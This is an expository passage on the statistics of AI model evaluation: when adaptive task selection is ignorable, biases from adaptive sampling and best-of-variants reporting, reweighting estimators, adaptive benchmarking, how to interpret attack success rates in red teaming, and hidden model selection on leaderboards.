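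The reason is visible in the likelihood. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the pass probabilities on easy and hard tasks, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the probabilities of the evaluator's successive choices, each given everything recorded up to that point. Suppose the evaluator runs an easy task (pass), a hard one (fail), another hard one (fail) and another easy one (pass). If outcomes are independent once the task type is fixed, this record has probability

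c₁θ₁ × c₂(1 − θ₂) × c₃(1 − θ₂) × c₄θ₁ = c₁c₂c₃c₄ × θ₁²(1 − θ₂)².

With s passes in m easy trials and r passes in k hard ones, the same rearrangement gives

c₁c₂…cₙ × θ₁ˢ(1 − θ₁)ᵐ⁻ˢ × θ₂ʳ(1 − θ₂)ᵏ⁻ʳ.

As with stopping rules, the product of the c's does not involve θ₁ or θ₂, so the numbers of passes and trials for each type are sufficient. The analyst does not need to know the c's. An evaluator may choose the next task on a hunch, as long as the hunch is based on no information about the system from outside the record.

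Private testing violates the first condition. Suppose a benchmark's tasks look alike, but the system passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A developer privately tries each task once and puts only the tasks that passed into the official evaluation. Nine tenths of those will be from the easier half, so the official pass rate will be about 82%, although the average over the whole benchmark is 50%. The official log looks like that of an ordinary evaluation, and no calculation from it can correct for the selection.

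The second condition fails if, for example, an evaluator already knows the system's pass probabilities and picks a mixture of tasks that will bring the score to about 50%. An analyst who ignores the mixture then discards evidence about the system.

### What the log must contain

Selection is ignorable only if the log includes everything about the system that influenced the choices. That includes the task, task type and outcome of every trial, even pilot trials that the evaluator regarded as practice. If the evaluator gave some tasks extra attempts because of earlier results, the log must also record the number of attempts on each task.

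Educational testing has dealt with the same problem for decades. In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call selection internal if it depends on earlier performance in the same test, and external if it depends on something else, such as the test taker's level of education. The test record contains the reasons for internal selection, but someone has to add the reasons for external selection.

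External selection can distort estimates of task difficulty. Suppose an evaluator gives task X only to large models and task Y only to small ones, and the two tasks are equally hard. If the large models pass X 80% of the time and the small ones pass Y 40% of the time, an analyst who treats all the models as one population will conclude that X is much easier. If the analyst instead records each model's size and allows the two groups to differ in ability, the gap in pass rates is no longer evidence that X is easier. To compare X with Y, the analyst would still need some tasks that both groups attempted.

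*Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* applies Rubin's concepts about missing data to alternate test forms, targeted testing, adaptive testing, time limits and omitted responses. Time limits and omissions are the most troublesome, since people often skip a question, or run out of time on it, because they find it hard. An AI evaluation has the same problem if the evaluator discards attempts that a time limit cut short.

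A log can also satisfy Rubin's first condition when the procedure that produced it does not. Suppose faulty software loses each failed attempt independently with probability 1/2 and never loses a successful one. One log contains three passes and two fails, and the evaluator knows it is complete because only five attempts were started. The probability that both fails were recorded is 1/4 whatever θ is, so the likelihood is still proportional to θ³(1 − θ)². But if θ is 0.5, the recorded pass rate over many logs from this software tends to 2/3.

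*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) separates these two ideas. Data are "realised" missing at random if the condition holds for the values and gaps that actually occurred, and "everywhere" missing at random if it would hold for every possible pattern. Rubin defined the realised version, but most later authors used the stronger "everywhere" version, some while citing him. The five complete attempts satisfy only the realised version. That is enough for an analyst who works from the likelihood, but an analyst who judges a method by its long-run error rate must also consider the possible logs from which fails would have been missing.

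### Sufficient counts, biased averages

Rubin's conditions are stricter for inference from sampling distributions than for likelihood inference. The data must also be "observed at random", meaning that which data are missing cannot depend on the recorded values. Adaptive evaluators break this condition when they choose tasks based on earlier results, so their averages may not have the usual sampling properties, even when the selection can be ignored in likelihood inference.

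Suppose an evaluator makes a second attempt at a task only if the first one passes, and θ is 0.5:

| Record | Probability | Recorded pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pass, fail | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pass, pass | 0.25 | 1 |

The average recorded rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, below the true pass rate of 0.5. The average is too low because the evaluator makes a second attempt only after a pass, so the second attempt can lower a lucky first result but never raise an unlucky one. If the evaluator instead made a second attempt only after a fail, the average would be 0.625.

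The number of passes and the number of attempts are still sufficient for θ. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform distribution over θ would estimate 1/3, 1/2 and 3/4 from the three records. Across many systems whose θ follows that distribution, these estimates average 0.5, the true mean, while the recorded rates average only 0.42. The likelihood therefore contains the information needed for sound estimates, but the plain pass rate is a poor way to use it.

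Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the downward bias is general. Their theorem covers a procedure that repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample, such as several prompts or several models, under two conditions:

- Other things being equal, a better average so far never makes an option less likely to be chosen.
- When an option is not chosen, its results do not affect which of the others is.

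Every option's sample average is then correct in expectation if the number of samples from that option does not depend on its results, and too low otherwise. Several standard algorithms for finding the best option satisfy both conditions.

In the smallest case that Nie and colleagues work out, two options with pass probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ get one trial each, and a third trial goes to whichever did better, with ties going to the first. The bias of the second option's average is

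−½ × μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁).

Setting μ₁ to 0 and μ₂ to 0.5 gives a bias of −0.125, which matches the average of 0.375 above. If both are 0.5, each average is 0.0625 too low. In simulations with two or five options and between 8 and 40 total samples, the bias was between 0.25 and 0.37 standard deviations of a single observation. With more samples, the bias nearly vanished for a procedure that kept choosing an option at random 10% of the time, but it persisted for one that always chose the current leader.

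One remedy is to take two samples whenever the procedure chooses an option, using one to guide later choices and keeping the other for estimation. The average of the reserved samples is unbiased but uses only half the data. In these simulations, its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the biased average. Nie and colleagues also developed a method that adds random noise to the choices and then adjusts the likelihood for the selection rule. It removed at least 82% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error in every setting, but an evaluator must plan for it before collecting the data.

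### Reweighting by selection probability

An evaluator who records how likely each choice was can correct an average directly. Suppose the second attempt now happens with probability 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a fail, and θ is still 0.5. The plain pass rate averages 0.425. To correct it, the evaluator divides the second outcome by the probability that the attempt would happen (0.8 or 0.2), counts a missing second attempt as 0, and averages the result with the first outcome. A pass on an attempt that had a 20% chance of happening counts as five passes, to make up for the four times in five when the attempt would not have happened. The corrected average is 0.5 in expectation.

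This correction can add a lot of noise. A fail followed by a pass produces an estimate of (0 + 5)/2, or 2.5, which cannot be a probability. The standard error is 0.63, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional attempts. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, reweighting had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the biased average. Reweighting also requires every possible trial to have some chance of selection. In the original example, a second attempt never follows a fail, so no weight can correct for the missing outcomes.

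Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, reduce the noise by reweighting only the errors of a prediction. Their method estimates benchmark accuracy from a limited number of questions. It uses older models' results to predict the new model's chance of passing each question, and updates the predictions after every answer. If question i comes up with selection probability qᵢ on a benchmark of N questions, one draw gives the estimate

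average prediction + (outcome − prediction for question i)/(N × qᵢ).

For example, suppose the average prediction over 100 questions is 0.60, and the method draws a question with a prediction of 0.5 and a selection probability of 0.02. A pass adds a correction of 0.5/(100 × 0.02) = 0.25, giving an estimate of 0.85, and a fail subtracts the same amount, giving 0.35. Averaged over possible draws, the correction equals the true accuracy minus the average prediction, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, though better predictions make it less noisy. The final estimate is the average over all draws.

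The selection rule gives higher probability to questions whose outcome is uncertain and, early on, to those that would most improve the predictions. It also spreads a small share of the probability, typically 5%, evenly over all questions, so that no question's selection probability qᵢ is close enough to zero to produce very large weights.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on public results for about 4,400 models. They used the older half as history and evaluated the newer half on two collections with 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With complete historical data, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to be as precise as the method. The method's 95% intervals had close to the intended coverage, falling short by less than a percentage point at the smallest sample sizes.

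Part of the fivefold gain seems to come from a weak baseline. According to the formula Wu and colleagues give, their uniform sampling divides the number of passes by the planned number of questions, although the actual number varies at random. For a model with 40% accuracy, this gives about 1.7 times the variance of an ordinary random sample of fixed size. The advantage over the best competing method is a better guide to the gain, and was equivalent to having 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions. With only 0.1% of the historical results available, this advantage was small, and it disappeared at the two largest sample sizes.

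The coverage guarantee is approximate and holds only when the number of questions is fixed in advance, so an evaluator who wants to stop once the interval looks narrow enough needs a confidence sequence instead. Hsu and Shekhar's analysis suggests why uniform selection did well in their tests of such sequences. Very small selection probabilities produce very large weights, so the bets used to construct a confidence sequence must stay small, and the intervals shrink slowly.

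### Adaptive testing

Computerised exams often choose each question according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply this idea to language models. They start from the two-parameter model, in which every task has a difficulty and a discrimination. After each answer, their method re-estimates the model's ability and selects the unused task with the highest Fisher information about it, which is

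d² × P(1 − P),

where d is the task's discrimination and P is the probability that a model of the estimated ability passes. The information is greatest when the difficulty equals the ability, so that P is 0.5. For a task with a discrimination of 2, it is 1.0 at that point, 0.42 if the ability is one unit higher or lower, and 0.01 if it is three units away. A model that has outgrown a task therefore reveals almost nothing by passing it.

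These choices depend only on earlier answers and on task parameters estimated beforehand from other models, so the selection is ignorable and the likelihood for ability needs no correction.

However, raw accuracy on the selected tasks is nearly useless for comparing models. A weak model gets easy tasks and a strong model gets hard ones, and if the selection works well, both pass about half of them. To compare the models, a reader needs to know which tasks each one attempted and the parameters of those tasks. Reweighting cannot recover benchmark accuracy either, because the rule always picks the most informative task and gives all others no chance of selection. The comparison depends entirely on the two-parameter model, whereas the intervals of Wu and colleagues do not require their predictive model to be right.

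Hofmann and colleagues estimated the task parameters from 102 models' results on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They then evaluated six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. To separate the effect of the ability scale from that of adaptive selection, they compared three methods:

| Measure (lower is better) | Tasks | Random tasks, accuracy | Random tasks, ability | Adaptive tasks, ability |
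|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation during training | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The first measure is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same skill. Most of the improvement on this measure came from scoring models by estimated ability instead of accuracy. The second measure adds up the changes in score from one point in training to the next and divides the sum by the overall change, so a method can't do well just by being insensitive. Adaptive selection accounted for about two fifths of the improvement on the second measure with 10 tasks and all of it with 500.

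Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a set of 100 adaptively chosen questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

The method works less well for a model stronger than all those used to estimate the questions' parameters. Questions that none of the earlier models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so when a much better model reaches them, as it soon does, the estimates don't distinguish the harder ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. Their experiments evaluated models of 2.8 to 65 billion parameters during training, so they don't show how well the method would rank the most capable systems.

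### Attack success rates

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. It is usually adaptive, since testers build on whatever came close to working. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the proportion of attempts or targets on which the testers succeeded. Kaur argues that this rate depends on the search procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of threat considered and how the testers sampled, as well as on the model.

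The number of attempts per target can by itself greatly change the success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.01, the success rate is 1% with one attempt per target and 63% with up to 100.

To judge what a result says about safety, one has to ask how often the same procedure would succeed against a safe model. Let q₁ be the probability that a whole search succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability if it is safe. A successful search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q₁/q₀, and an unsuccessful one multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur's illustrative values give the following results:

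| q₁ (unsafe model) | q₀ (safe model) | Odds of unsafe after a success | Odds of unsafe after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | multiplied by 9 | divided by 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | multiplied by 1.06 | divided by 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | unchanged | unchanged |

All three procedures succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model, but the last provides no evidence because it succeeds equally often against a safe one. This could happen if, for instance, the scoring rule counts harmless answers as harmful. Five failed searches with the second procedure are weaker evidence of safety than one failed search with the first.

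A procedure that separates safe from unsafe models well can also replace much passive testing. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one to 1 in 2,000, one failed search with the first procedure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses to fixed prompts. In practice q₀ is hard to estimate, because testers need comparison models that they already know to be safe in the relevant respect. Without such a comparison, testers can tell from an attack success rate that a search found failures, but not how strongly those failures count against the model.

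### The best of several variants

When a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, which is the opposite of the bias Nie and colleagues studied. Suppose ten variants all have a true pass rate of 60%, and each attempts its own 100 independent tasks. The average score is 60%, but the highest of the ten scores is about 67.5% on average. Any one variant has a 6% chance of scoring 68% or more, but there is a 47% chance that at least one of the ten will.

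The same happens if a developer runs one model ten times and reports the best run, which beats the others mostly by luck. Reporting the best run differs from pass@10, which takes the best of ten attempts separately for each task.

The published score is not ignorable data, because the decision to publish it depended on nine unpublished scores. If F(s) is the probability that one variant has at most s passes, the probability that the best of k independent variants has exactly s is

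F(s)ᵏ − F(s − 1)ᵏ,

which is not proportional to the ordinary likelihood θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Publishing all ten counts would restore the ordinary likelihood for each variant. The developer could instead test the winner again on new tasks and report only that result, which gives an unbiased estimate for the same reason that reserved samples do.

Variants that attempt the same tasks have correlated scores, which reduces the advantage of picking the best. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two scores, the highest of the ten averages about 65%, and with 0.9 it averages about 62%.

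### Hidden selection on leaderboards

Leaderboard readers usually don't know how many unpublished variants were tested or how correlated they are. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues documented that Meta had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before releasing the best one. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many such variants it would take to undermine a published lead.

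For a given lead over a fixed competitor, Yang and Chen's method calculates the largest number of hidden variants at which the lead would still be statistically significant, assuming a minimum correlation between the variants' scores. It does not estimate how many variants the developer tried. Because the correlation is unknown, the result is a curve across possible minimum correlations. With one variant, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. With 27 variants, it must exceed between about 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors in the scenarios they consider, or 2.9 under a correction that assumes nothing about the correlation.

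The correlation is hard to estimate from published results. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 after pooling all questions from two benchmarks. But the ranking used the average of the two benchmark scores. Most of the random variation in that average came from the smaller benchmark, GSM8K, where the models agreed less often. The correlation between the average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated the subjects in MMLU, rather than single questions, as the random sample. The right correction therefore depends on which population of tasks the ranking is meant to represent.

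They then examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the leads were not statistically significant even without any allowance for hidden variants. Ordinary sampling error alone was therefore enough to put most of the ranking in doubt. This does not show that the lower-ranked models were equally good, and adjacent models are the hardest pairs to separate.

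Hidden selection affected the few claims that remained. The third-ranked model's lead was no longer supported if the developer had tried three or more variants. The first-ranked model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors, was supported only if the hidden variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after a further adjustment for quantities estimated from the published winner. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors was still supported after every adjustment that Yang and Chen report.

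Their calculation assumes that the scores are approximately normal and that the developer fixed the set of variants before testing. It does not cover a developer who uses each benchmark result to design the next variant, which is also adaptive choice, but of models rather than tasks. Yang and Chen had no complete record of any developer's private tests, so they could not confirm that the set of variants was fixed in advance for any model they audited.
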